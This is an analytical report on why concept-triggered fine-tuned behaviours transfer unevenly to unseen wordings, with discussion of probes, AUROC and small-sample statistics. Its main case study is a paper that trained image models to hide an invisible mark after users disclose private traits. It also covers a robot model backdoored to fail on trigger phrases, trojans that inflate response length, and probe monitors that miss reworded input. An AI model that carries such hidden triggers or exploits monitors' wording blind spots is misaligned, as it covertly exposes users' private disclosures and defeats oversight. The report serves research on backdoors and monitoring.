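# Why some concepts generalise poorly to held-out wording in language models

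## What it means to learn a concept instead of a list of words

Developers can use examples to train a language model further so that it reacts in a chosen way whenever a certain subject comes up. Suppose the subject is pregnancy and the training examples contain "I am pregnant" and "I am expecting". A user then writes "My due date is coming up next month". An English speaker would understand from any of these sentences that the writer is pregnant, but the model may not react to the third, which has no words in common with the other two.

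The sentences are test material from *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026), in which Braun, Grebe and colleagues trained image-generating chat models to hide an invisible mark in their pictures once a user had disclosed something private. They wrote eleven phrasings of each disclosure by hand, trained the models on six and tested them on the other five. In this report, pregnancy is a *concept*, a meaning that many different words or sentences can express. Each phrasing is a *wording* of the concept, the eleven together are its *paraphrase set*, and the five left out of training are *held-out wordings*.

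Held-out wordings are necessary because two different rules fit the training sentences perfectly. One is to react when the text contains "pregnant" or "expecting", and the other is to react when somebody is going to have a baby. Only the second rule is right about both "My due date is coming up next month", which implies a pregnancy without using either word, and "I am expecting a parcel", which uses "expecting" but isn't about pregnancy.

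This matters because people build content filters, monitors and behavioural tests from finite lists of examples, but users choose their own wording. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how small classifiers that read a model's internal state grew from a diagnostic tool into active safety monitors. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that such a monitor can learn from tens to hundreds of labelled examples, almost always written by another language model. A monitor that has learned only the phrasings in those examples will appear to work well until a user expresses the same idea in different words.

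### Tokens, layers and fine-tuning

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains that a token's activation can draw on all earlier tokens but no later ones, and that the model's answer comes from the last token's activation after the final layer.

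At the model's input, "pregnant" and "due" are different tokens, each with its own list of numbers. The list for "due" is the same in "due date" and in "due to rain". In later layers, the model combines each token with what came before it, so the activation at "date" can reflect what kind of date it is, and the activation at the end of the sentence can reflect that the speaker will have a baby. A sentence containing "pregnant" and one containing "due date" start far apart, and whether their activations end up close together depends on what the model has learned.

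Most of that learning happens in *pretraining*, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter, later phase that trains the model on examples of behaviour the developer wants. It often trains only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added alongside the frozen original weights.

A *trigger* is the word, phrase or meaning that should switch on a behaviour trained in this way. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish triggers that are arbitrary strings ("the prompt ends in abc123") from semantic ones ("the year is 2028"). A string trigger requires no generalisation, because the string is either present or absent. A semantic trigger can be worded in more ways than anyone could list, so the training data can only sample them. In one case, a version of Llama 3.1 8B learned to reply "I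 won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any request related to fruit. It gave that reply to 91 of 100 held-out fruit requests and to 1 of 100 unrelated ones. That is a good result, but it doesn't separate new sentences about familiar fruits from any sentences about new fruits, which are not equally hard tests.

### Directions, probes and AUROC

An activation made of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual picture, in which inputs with similar features are near one another in this space, and how far an input lies along a certain direction reflects how strongly it has a particular feature.

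There is a simple recipe for finding such a direction. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, average the activations in each group at a given layer, and subtract:

*v* = *μ*(with the concept) − *μ*(without the concept)

The result *v* is the *concept direction*. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses this method for pairs such as valid and invalid arguments, taking the activation at the last token before the model gives its label. To score a new text, we multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in *v* and add up the products. A text with a high score counts as having the concept.

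In a toy case, each activation has only two numbers. Texts with the concept average (3, 1) and texts without it average (1, 1), so the direction is the difference, (2, 0). An average text with the concept scores 6, and an average text without it scores 2. A text that expresses the concept in held-out wording has the activation (1.2, 4) and scores 2.4, so it looks like a text without the concept. Its second number is unusually high, perhaps because this model represents due dates and ultrasound scans there, but the direction gives that number no weight because the two training groups did not differ on it.

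A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to tell whether a concept is present. The concept direction can serve as a probe, though trained probes usually do better on the kind of text they were trained on. The reason, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), is that a direction separates the two groups badly if texts within each group vary a lot along it, even when the groups' averages are far apart. The standard correction, the Fisher discriminant, multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance, which in effect gives less weight to activation values that vary for unrelated reasons.

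Representing a concept as a straight line is a simplification. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list concepts that models arrange in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. They also argue that a claim about a concept direction has a definite meaning only for a specific model, layer, concept definition and dataset.

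Probes are usually evaluated by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three texts with the concept score 9, 7 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2, then eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it can be perfect on held-out wordings that a monitor could miss. If those wordings all score 4 and neutral texts score 3 or less, the AUROC is 1, but a monitor with its alarm set at 5 misses all of them.

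### The wording gap

The *wording gap* is performance on trained wordings minus performance on held-out wordings of the same concept. For example, a hypothetical model that reacts to 98% of texts with a trained wording and 55% of texts with a held-out one has a wording gap of 43 percentage points.

The 55% average detection rate on held-out wordings has to be compared with the false alarm rate. If the model also reacts to half of all neutral texts, it has learned almost nothing about the new wordings, whereas a false alarm rate of 1% would show that it has learned a good deal. The average can also hide different patterns. Five held-out wordings with rates of 98, 95, 70, 8 and 4% average 55%, and so do five wordings at 55% each. In the first case, the model treats some phrasings as pregnancy and others as small talk, and it would be useful to know what the last two have in common. In the second,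 it is uncertain about all of them. A small gap between the training and held-out wordings is also a poor result if the model reacts to only 60% of the wordings it trained on.

### How far a test moves from the training examples

Held-out wording can differ from the trained wording by a little or a lot. The table shows four degrees of difference. Its examples are invented, except for the pregnancy sentences already quoted.

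| Step | In training | In the test | What the model must already connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence template | "I am pregnant" | "My sister says she is pregnant" | Nothing beyond the word itself |
| Close synonym | "I am pregnant" | "I am expecting" | Two expressions with one meaning |
| Other member of the category | Requests about apples and bananas | A request about papayas | A papaya is a fruit |
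| Indirect description | "I am pregnant", "I am expecting" | "My due date is coming up next month" | A due date, said of oneself, implies a pregnancy |

Not every concept has all four. Fruit has members and pregnancy does not, at least not in the same sense.

Researchers have drawn up similar scales. *ALRM* (2026), on language models that control robots, sorts reworded instructions into synonym swaps, changes of syntax, changes of style such as typos or added chit-chat, and instructions that need inference, such as asking for the sourest fruit when the robot should pick the lemon. The order of such a scale reflects how much the text changes, and a given model's performance need not fall with each step. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction for honesty on 106 held-out questions, reworded by swapping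 words, by restructuring the sentence, and by translating it into another language and back. AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of rewording. Performance was already close to guessing after the mildest change, so the harsher ones could not lower it much further.

The size of the step to a held-out wording also depends on what was in the training set. Braun and colleagues held out "I was raised Hindu" for the concept of being Hindu, but their training wordings included "I follow the Hindu faith", so a model could recognise the held-out sentence from the word "Hindu" alone. "I go to the mandir every week for puja" doesn't contain that word, yet both sentences count equally as held-out wordings.

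People often write about a topic without naming it. *IndoBERT-Relevancy* (2026), which presents a topic classifier for Indonesian text, gives the example of someone who complains about rising prices without mentioning them, by saying that their money buys less and less at the market. A significant portion of the relevant social media posts contained no topic keyword, and a classifier trained only on keyword-rich examples will systematically miss such posts.

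Some language models do represent concepts and not just lists of words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over 1,200 short stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They then wrote twelve messages that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. Activations aligned most clearly with the direction for the intended emotion. They also changed only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the activations along the emotion directions changed with it. This second test changes the meaning while keeping nearly all the words, the reverse of a test on held-out wordings. A model that had learned only a list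 of words would fail both. The experiment shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups these situations by meaning, but 1,200 stories offer far more variety than a handful of phrasings, and it remains open whether fine-tuning on so few would make use of that grouping.

### A missing grouping and an unused one

A fine-tuned model can react to "I am pregnant" but ignore a mention of the due date for two reasons. In a *missing grouping*, the pretrained model never grouped the new wording with the others, so the behaviour had no shared feature to depend on. In an *unused grouping*, the pretrained model did group them, but the trained behaviour depends on something else, such as the token "pregnant". Both produce the same 55% score on a behavioural test.

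Examining a model's activations can separate what it represents from what it says. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested whether a frozen model, Qwen3-4B, could identify machine faults, using both a probe on its activations and a direct question on identical test items. The probe could decode whether a fault was present, but the model's answers did not reliably report it. *RepProbe* (2026), which compares probes and answers on counting repeated actions in videos, gives a good reason to credit the model rather than the probe when a linear probe on the final state succeeds. Such a probe has no more capacity than the model's own last step from activations to words, which is also linear, so anything the probe recovers was available to that step.

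Laubrock tested language models on pairs of one true and one false statement, including negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly in all six pretrained models, but several of those models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, corrected the answers. Part of the correction came from changes to the representation of the statement itself in the lower layers, and this contribution was strong in one of the four models where Laubrock traced it. A real failure can therefore combine a poor representation with a failure to use the information it contains.

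The same comparison works for wordings. A probe fitted on the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, learns to separate the trained wordings from neutral sentences and then scores the held-out wordings. If the AUROC is high and the fine-tuned model still ignores the held-out wordings, the pretrained model already grouped them with the trained ones, but the fine-tuned model doesn't use that grouping. Fitting the probe on the held-out wordings themselves would not test this, because with fewer examples than dimensions, some linear boundary will nearly always separate any two groups.

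A low AUROC is harder to interpret. The probe learned from the same few sentences as the fine-tuned model, so it may rely on the same words. It may also have been trained to detect the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues discuss a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The activations did represent the board, but in a form the first probes did not fit. Concluding that a concept is missing therefore requires probes to fail repeatedly, on different layers and with more varied training sentences.

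*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in the model Gemma that a probe could read on new prompts, but pushing the activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the choices the signal should have governed. So even if a probe can read a grouping with high AUROC, it may be hard to attach a behaviour to that grouping through fine-tuning.

What fine-tuning can repair also depends on which weights are trained. In BAGEL, one of the two models Braun and colleagues used, the adapters changed only the part that generates images, and the weights that process the conversation stayed fixed. If the text activations grouped "I am pregnant" with "My due date is coming up next month", that grouping had to come from pretraining. Fine-tuning could train the image generator to use that grouping, or to link each trained wording to the hidden mark separately. Separate links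 would not help with wording that was not in the training set.

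## How much concepts differ when tested on unseen wordings

A model can react to every new wording of one concept but miss more than 40% of the messages that express another, even with the same training recipe. Braun and colleagues measured this for thirteen personal disclosures, such as having depression, having a criminal record and having just lost a job. They trained separate copies of two models, OmniGen2 and BAGEL, to react to each disclosure.

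### Thirteen disclosures on two models

For each concept, Braun and colleagues trained on one canonical sentence, such as "I have depression", and five of its ten paraphrases, chosen at random. They wrote paraphrases ranging from near-synonyms to sentences that never name the attribute, because people who mention something private in passing are more likely to do so indirectly.

Each test used 500 chats with a disclosure and 500 without one, with the same picture requests in both groups. A detector scored every picture for signs of the reaction. The *detection rate* is the share of disclosure chats that score above a cutoff. Braun and colleagues set the cutoff so that 5% of the chats without a disclosure also score above it, or 1% in a stricter version. They also varied the amount of small talk between the disclosure and the picture request, from none to three exchanges.

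On OmniGen2, held-out wordings of depression reached 100.0% at every distance and both cutoffs. At the 5% cutoff, being Hindu reached 99.0 to 100.0%, while pregnancy stayed at about 81%. On BAGEL, pregnancy did best of the three, at 99.0 to 99.6%, and the other two ranged from 94.4 to 99.8%. The remaining ten concepts averaged 88.9 to 93.2% on OmniGen2 and 85.2 to 96.6% on BAGEL, depending on the distance.

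OmniGen2's rate of 100.0% on the held-out sentences for depression means that it reacted to all of them, including the indirect "I feel hopeless and empty most days and can't get out of bed". The training set included another indirect sentence, "Nothing brings me any joy anymore", but the two share almost no words. Indirect wording evidently doesn't prevent transfer by itself.

A weak reaction to a held-out sentence can apparently also depend on what picture the user asks for afterwards. With no small talk between the sentence and the picture request, the average for BAGEL's ten other concepts fell from 85.2% to 62.7% when the requests came from a different collection, although the three named concepts stayed above 91%.

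Most of these figures also don't give a wording gap, because the detection rate on the trained wordings is missing. Braun and colleagues report that rate for "I like antifa" on OmniGen2. In a separate run with the same recipe, that exact sentence was detected 99.8% of the time, against 100.0% for held-out wordings, so the gap is about zero. They don't report it for being autistic, which reached only 57.2% on held-out wordings with the same model. The model may have learned the trained sentences well and failed to generalise, or it may have learned the reaction badly altogether.

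### Training on one sentence or on six wordings

Braun and colleagues trained each model a second time for ten of the concepts, using only the canonical sentence. The table gives the detection rates (%) on paraphrases at the 5% cutoff.

| Concept | BAGEL, one sentence | BAGEL, six wordings | OmniGen2, one sentence | OmniGen2, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a criminal record | 15.2 | 95.4 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
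| Just got fired | 21.6 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Is bankrupt | 32.0 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 99.8 |
| Won the jackpot | 40.2 | 79.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Is gay | 44.6 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Is in recovery | 54.8 | 74.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Is HIV positive | 69.4 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| Is autistic | 78.8 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 57.2 |
| Likes antifa | 80.6 | 98.4 | 34.6 | 100.0 |
| Is Hindu | 92.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
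| Mean | 53.0 | 88.6 | 85.5 | 91.8 |

On BAGEL, all ten concepts improved when the model was trained on more wordings. If the extra wordings made no difference, all ten would move in the same direction only about once in 500 tries. The gains were largest for the concepts that did worst after training on a single sentence. "I have a criminal record" rose from 15.2 to 95.4%, whereas "I am Hindu" began at 92.4% and had little room to rise. Being Hindu, liking antifa and being autistic all reached 79 to 92% with one training sentence. For these three, Braun and colleagues go too far in concluding that paraphrased disclosures work on BAGEL only because of paraphrase training.

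The criminal-record result also suggests that the low figure of 15.2% reflects an unused grouping rather than a missing one. BAGEL's text-processing weights never changed, so a held-out sentence about a criminal record produced the same activations in both runs. If training on six wordings could make the model react to that sentence, the activations already contained the information it needed when training on one sentence failed. There may not be a single grouping that covers all eleven wordings, though, since each held-out sentence may have been close to one of the five added paraphrases.

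OmniGen2's results were much less consistent. Its average rose by 6.3 points, but that gain came from "I like antifa", which went from 34.6 to 100.0%. The other nine concepts changed by an average of −0.3 points. Three of them got worse, including being autistic, which fell from 85.0 to 57.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it's hard to know whether the added wordings caused these drops or whether a second run would give different results.

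Every score in the table was probably on wording the models had not seen in training, although Braun and colleagues describe the test set for these pairs only as "paraphrased triggers". For the models trained on one sentence, every paraphrase is new. For the others, the scores for being Hindu (94.4% and 99.0%) are identical to those in the main results with no small talk, where the test used only the five held-out paraphrases.

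The two runs in a pair may have been scored on different tests. The models trained on one sentence could have been tested on all ten paraphrases. Their test may also have been smaller, perhaps 100 chats, because nine of the ten one-sentence scores on OmniGen2 are whole percentages, which would be unlikely with 500 chats. These mismatches could not explain a rise of 80 points, but they make differences of a few points hard to interpret.

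### Hard for one model and easy for the other

The two models differ in which concepts are hard, so difficulty isn't a property of the concept alone. After training on six wordings, "being in recovery" scored 100.0% on OmniGen2 and 74.6% on BAGEL, the lowest of BAGEL's ten scores in the table. "Being HIV positive" was second-lowest on OmniGen2 and second-highest on BAGEL. After one training sentence, "liking antifa" was by far the hardest concept for OmniGen2 and the second-easiest for BAGEL.

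The rank correlation between two lists is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if their orders are unrelated. Calculated from the table, it is 0.01 for the models trained on one sentence and −0.33 for those trained on six wordings. With only ten concepts, a correlation of −0.33 could easily arise by chance, so the data show no sign of a shared order and little evidence of a reversed one.

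Most of the difficulty ranking doesn't carry over between models, but one concept may be an exception. It is included in the main results but missing from the table. The published averages imply that it scored about 70% on OmniGen2 and 60% on BAGEL. If that calculation is right, it was one of the hardest concepts on both models.

The held-out sentences were probably the same for both models, because a random seed decided which paraphrases to hold out and Braun and colleagues used the same seed for all their main runs. If so, the changed order can't come from giving BAGEL easier sentences about pregnancy. It could come from the models themselves, or from their training, which differed in which weights it changed and when it stopped. With only one run per concept, it could also come from chance in the training.

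Braun and colleagues write that they don't fully explain why some disclosures work better than others. They offer three guesses, "linguistic salience, contextual embedding, and pretraining frequency", but test none of them. As these terms are usually used, salience is how much a phrase stands out from the surrounding text. A contextual embedding is the activation a model computes for a phrase in its context, so this guess is related to synonym spread. Pretraining frequency is how often the phrase occurred in the pretraining text.

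Of the three guesses, salience is the weakest explanation for the changed order, because it is mainly a property of the sentence and both models received the same sentences. Activations and pretraining text can differ between models, so the other two guesses could explain why pregnancy is easy for BAGEL and harder for OmniGen2.

### Cases of broad transfer

Other researchers report that trained behaviour carries over to new wordings with little loss, but most of them changed the wording much less than Braun and colleagues did.

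*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot-control model to fail in one of four specific ways when an instruction opened with one of four phrases. The paper then replaced one word in each phrase, so that "From the robot's perspective" became "From the robot's viewpoint". The intended failure still occurred in 89 to 95% of trials across four groups of simulated tasks, which the paper reports as a drop of 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. For some groups, however, these drops imply original failure rates that differ from those in the main results. Compared with the main results, the failure rate for the "viewpoint" version is about 4 points lower on average and 8.9 points lower in the worst group.

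The transfer is still real, because each phrase calls for a different failure, so the model can't be reacting to just any extra words at the start of an instruction. But the test phrase still begins with "From the robot's", and no other trigger does, so a model that had learned only those three words would pass without knowing that "viewpoint" means "perspective".

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested looser rephrasings of an instruction used in training. In emergent misalignment, training on narrowly harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Saxena trained models on bad medical advice that always came with an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. With the trained instruction, 21.8% of answers from Qwen 2.5 14B were misaligned, compared with 11.2% and 10.0% for two rephrasings and fewer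 than 0.2% without any such instruction.

Saxena concludes that the model responds to the meaning of the instruction rather than its surface form, but the rates support only a weaker claim, that the model doesn't need the exact string. Both rephrasings kept the tags, which are very unusual in ordinary requests, and the effect still fell by about half. In a second experiment, the training instruction was to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck", which gave a rate of 17.5%. The variants "it quacks like a duck", "it walks like a duck" and "it's probably a duck" gave 23.8, 17.5 and 15.0%. All of them contain the word "duck", and the experiment didn't test "goose" or an equally odd opening unrelated to birds. The results therefore also fit a model that responds to a single rare word.

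In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models with the key word replaced. The models learned to write a short summary when the request began with "Tersely" and a long one when it began with "Verbosely". In one version, a small share of the training examples paired "Briefly" with a long summary. Afterwards, "Briefly" produced summaries 6.8 times as long as "Tersely" did on Qwen3-0.6B and 7.1 times as long on Qwen3-8B. The effect extended to "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly", which were never used in training. Such synonyms produced summaries nearly as long as those for "Verbosely".

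Part of this had nothing to do with "Briefly", because control models trained without the altered examples also wrote much longer summaries for these synonyms than for "Tersely". The altered examples made the effect considerably larger. The control models had learned to write short summaries when they saw one particular word, and this carried over only partly to other words for the same request. The experiment was about broad transfer, but its control group also shows a wording gap.

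It is also unclear what the altered models learned. "Tersely" is also a synonym of "briefly", yet it produced summaries within 9% of the normal length, because most of the training examples taught the model to keep them short. The model may have learned that requests for brevity call for a long summary, with "Tersely" as an exception. It may instead have learned to write at length for anything other than "Tersely". Li and colleagues tested words for brevity, and both rules predict long summaries for all of them. A neutral request such as "Carefully summarize the above text" would help to distinguish the two rules.

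The table places these tests on the scale of how far a held-out wording moves from the training examples.

| Test | Trained wording | Held-out wording | Step on the scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | "From the robot's perspective" | "From the robot's viewpoint" | Close synonym, most of the phrase kept | Reported loss of 0.8 to 1.6 points |
| Saxena, tags | An instruction to respond within two tags | An instruction to wrap the response between the same tags | New sentence template | 21.8% falls to 11.2% |
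| Saxena, duck | "it looks like a duck" | "it quacks like a duck" | New sentence template | 17.5% rises to 23.8% |
| Li and colleagues | "Briefly" | "succinctly" | Close synonym | Far longer summaries, partly so without the altered examples |
| Braun and colleagues | "I am expecting" | "My due date is coming up next month" | Mixed, up to indirect description | 57.2 to 100.0%, depending on concept and model |

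Only Braun and colleagues tested indirect descriptions. The other experiments can't show that robot phrases or requests for brevity are easier concepts than pregnancy, because nobody tested them on wording as indirect as a mention of a due date. The same problem can arise within a single study. The held-out example "I was raised Hindu" repeats a key word from training, while both published held-out examples for pregnancy avoid the word "pregnant". Part of the difference between two concepts may therefore come from their test sets.

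### Five wordings are a sample of five

The 500 test chats contain only five different held-out sentences, each used about a hundred times, so the test is less precise than its size suggests. If the detection rate is 80%, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 76 to 84%, but it treats the 500 chats as independent evidence about the concept.

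The uncertainty has two parts. Suppose a test uses *k* wordings and *n* chats per wording. Then

variance of the measured rate = (between-wording variance) / *k* + (residual variance) / (*k* × *n*)

The between-wording variance measures how much the detection rate differs from one wording to another. The residual variance comes from everything that changes between chats with the same wording, such as the small talk and the picture request. Adding chats shrinks only the residual term. The between-wording term shrinks only when the number of wordings, *k*, increases, so extra chats can't make up for having only five wordings.

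In an extreme case, the model always reacts to four of the five wordings and never to the fifth, so the average is 80%. The between-wording variance, estimated from the five rates 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, is 0.2. Dividing by five gives 0.04, and the square root is a standard error of 20 points, eleven times the figure based on chats. With so few wordings, the exact binomial interval for four successes in five tries is a better choice, and it runs from about 28 to 99%. The model might therefore react to anywhere from less than a third to nearly all of the ways people express the concept.

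Even five successes out of five give an interval from 48 to 100%. These intervals assume that the five wordings are a random sample of what users write, but a few researchers made them up and may have missed whole ways of talking about the subject.

### Did one pregnancy sentence fail?

OmniGen2's results for pregnancy closely resemble the extreme case, in which four of the five held-out wordings always pass the cutoff and the fifth passes only as often as a chat without a disclosure. This is an inference, because Braun and colleagues publish averages over the held-out wordings and no rate for each one. In the extreme case, the expected detection rate is 80% plus a fifth of the false alarm rate, or 81.0% at the 5% cutoff and 80.2% at the 1% cutoff. The reported rates are 80.6 to 81.0% at the 5% cutoff, and 80.0, 80.4 and 80.2% at the 1% cutoff for three of the four distances.

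The reported AUROC of 0.903 also fits one of the five wordings failing. Chats with the four working wordings would always outrank a neutral chat, and chats with the failing one would do so half the time, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. At the remaining distance, with one exchange of small talk, the rate at the 1% cutoff drops to 58.6%. This is close to what two failing wordings would give, so a second wording may score just high enough to pass the looser cutoff but not the stricter one.

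Other OmniGen2 results cluster in the same way. Of the twelve concepts with a published rate after training on six wordings, eight are at 99% or above. Having a criminal record, being pregnant and being HIV positive are all between 79 and 83%, which is consistent with one wording in five failing. Being autistic is at 57.2%, a little below the 62% that two failures would produce. BAGEL's rates are spread fairly evenly from 74.6 to 99.6%, which suggests that its reaction weakens gradually rather than failing completely on particular sentences.

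If this is right, a single sentence often makes the difference between an easy concept and a hard one on OmniGen2. For pregnancy, that sentence might be "I'm four months along", which doesn't say what the four months refer to, but confirming this would require the rates for each wording. BAGEL probably reacted to the sentence, whichever it was, because pregnancy scored at least 99% on that model at every distance.

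### Words as a fixed set

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Researchers would show a few dozen words to many volunteers, find a difference between two kinds of words, and conclude something about the language as a whole. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised them for treating the chosen words as a fixed set rather than a sample, when other words might have given a different result. As *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out, Coleman had raised the issue in 1964, but Clark's paper made it widely known.

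Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the standard tests report a nonexistent effect at least ten times as often as they should. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes nearly the same problem in brain-scanning studies, where most researchers would be wary of comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many compare equally small sets of pictures or words without concern.

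Studies of language models have the same weakness. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors that ignore grouping can be too small by a factor of three or more, and advises researchers to report the number of groups. It describes the usual corrections as highly unreliable when there are very few groups, for instance fewer than five models, and recommends treating such results as essentially descriptive. A test with five wordings is only just outside that range.

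Treating words as fixed is correct when the tested sentences are the whole population. If a filter has to catch eleven known sentences and nothing else, the smaller standard error is the right one. It is a mistake to treat words as fixed when using five sentences to draw conclusions about all the ways of saying that one is pregnant. A monitor that reads messages from the public has to be judged on that wider range of wordings.

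### A hard concept or an unlucky draw

With five wordings per concept, comparisons between concepts have very little statistical power. Suppose each wording either works or fails. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, then gives a significant difference at the 5% level only if one concept succeeds on all five wordings and the other on at most one, or if one succeeds on four and the other on none. Five successes against three gives a p-value of 0.44. By this standard, none of the differences between concepts after training on six wordings is statistically significant on either model.

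Comparisons that keep the wordings the same are more reliable. BAGEL's detection rate for a criminal record rises from 15.2% to 95.4% with extra wordings, and the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain the improvement if both runs used similar ones. The same applies to the difference between the two models on pregnancy. The data therefore support fairly well the claims that extra wordings help BAGEL and that the two models find different concepts hard. Support is much weaker for the claim that a criminal record is intrinsically harder to learn than a religion.

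The easiest improvement would be to publish a separate rate for each wording, since the data must already exist. This would show whether a concept at 80% fails on one wording or does somewhat poorly on all five. A researcher could also repeat the experiment with other splits, since there are 252 ways to hold out five paraphrases from ten and Braun and colleagues used one of them for each concept. Swapping the two halves would test every paraphrase as an unseen wording. A concept that scores low on both halves is probably hard for that model, but if its score rises from 60 to 100%, the split caused the low score. Swapping also changes the training sentences, so it would take several splits to tell whether the test wordings were difficult or the training wordings were poor.

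Using more wordings also reduces the standard error, but slowly. In the extreme case above, it would take about 80 wordings to bring it down to 5 points. Each wording can be tested in a small number of chats, since repeating it adds little once its rate is clear. Five hundred chats spread over 80 wordings would be far more informative than 500 spread over five, for the same compute. A fair comparison between concepts would also require each concept's wordings to have a similar mix of synonyms and indirect descriptions.

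With a larger set, a researcher can fit a statistical model that separates the variation due to the concept, the wording within a concept, the language model and chance in each run. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) does this for prompts, models and repeated answers to the same prompt. The same analysis of held-out wordings would show whether concepts differ by more than the chance selection of wordings would explain. It also applies to probes, whose scores likewise depend on which texts the test contains.

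When a concept is tested on only a few wordings, it is easy to explain a failure after the fact. If one sentence out of five fails, it is always possible to find something unusual about it, such as being the longest or the only one with a number in it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined prompts that ask a language model to grade answers, and tested whether six features of their wording, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb, explained how well different models agreed. The features seemed to account for 26 to 48% of the variance, but so did random groupings of five paraphrases. On average, splitting five items into two groups at random explains a quarter of the variance, and splitting them into three explains half. A proposed reason why some wordings fail therefore has to explain more of the variance than a random grouping would.

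## How scattered synonyms make a concept harder to learn

One possible cause of a wording gap is scatter among a concept's synonyms, which researchers can measure before they train anything. A model turns each wording of a concept into an activation, so the eleven wordings of pregnancy give eleven points. The points may be close together for one concept and scattered for another. If they are scattered, a held-out wording is more likely to lie far from the trained ones, and a model that learned only from those is less likely to react to it.

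*Synonym spread* measures this scatter. Each sentence gives one point, the activation at the end of the sentence at a given layer. The *size* of the cloud is the average squared distance of these points from their mean, and the spread is the square root of the size. The spread means little without other distances to compare it with. A spread of 10 is large if the nearest neutral sentences are 5 away from the mean, but small if they are 100 away.

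### A theory of learning from a few examples

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) calculates how often a very simple learner makes mistakes after learning from only a few examples. The researchers developed the theory for images, but the mathematics involves only clouds of points, so it can also describe wordings.

Suppose the learner has to distinguish sentences about pregnancy from neutral ones. It averages the activations of *m* pregnancy wordings and those of *m* neutral sentences separately, then assigns each new sentence to the nearer average. This is equivalent to using the concept direction as a probe, with the cutoff halfway between the two averages. The error is the share of held-out pregnancy wordings that the learner classifies as neutral, and it depends mainly on four properties of the clouds.

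The *signal* is the squared ratio of the distance between the two clouds' centres to the size of the pregnancy cloud. Scattered synonyms make that cloud larger. If its size doubles and the centres stay where they are, the signal falls to a quarter.

The *bias* is the size of the neutral cloud divided by the size of the pregnancy cloud, minus 1. It is zero when the clouds are the same size and negative when the pregnancy cloud is larger.

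The *dimension*, *D*, is roughly the number of directions in which the wordings vary. If the variation along direction *i* is *V*ᵢ, then *D* = (sum of *V*ᵢ)² / (sum of *V*ᵢ²). Equal variation in 20 directions gives a dimension of 20. Variation of 9 in one direction and 1 in another gives 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variation lies in one direction.

Each cloud's *overlap* measures how much the cloud varies along the line joining the two centres. In effect, it is the signal multiplied by the share of the cloud's variation that lies along this line. It would be large for pregnancy if, for example, "I am pregnant" lay far from the neutral sentences and "I'm four months along" lay close to them.

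These four quantities combine into a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ × (signal + bias / *m*) / √(1 / (*D* × *m*) + neutral overlap / *m* + pregnancy overlap)

The error is the area under a standard bell curve above this ratio, so a ratio of 0 gives an error of 50%, a ratio of 1 gives 16%, and a ratio of 2 gives 2.3%. The numerator reflects how much closer a held-out wording is, on average, to the pregnancy average than to the neutral one. The denominator reflects how much this difference varies across cases.

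Each part of the denominator has a different source. The term with *D* comes from accidental resemblance. The held-out wording and the trained wordings differ from the centre in different ways, and these differences sometimes line up or cancel. They rarely do either in a high-dimensional space, so a high dimension helps. The neutral overlap matters because the learner can only estimate the neutral centre. The pregnancy overlap arises because the held-out wording may lie closer to the neutral sentences than most wordings do.

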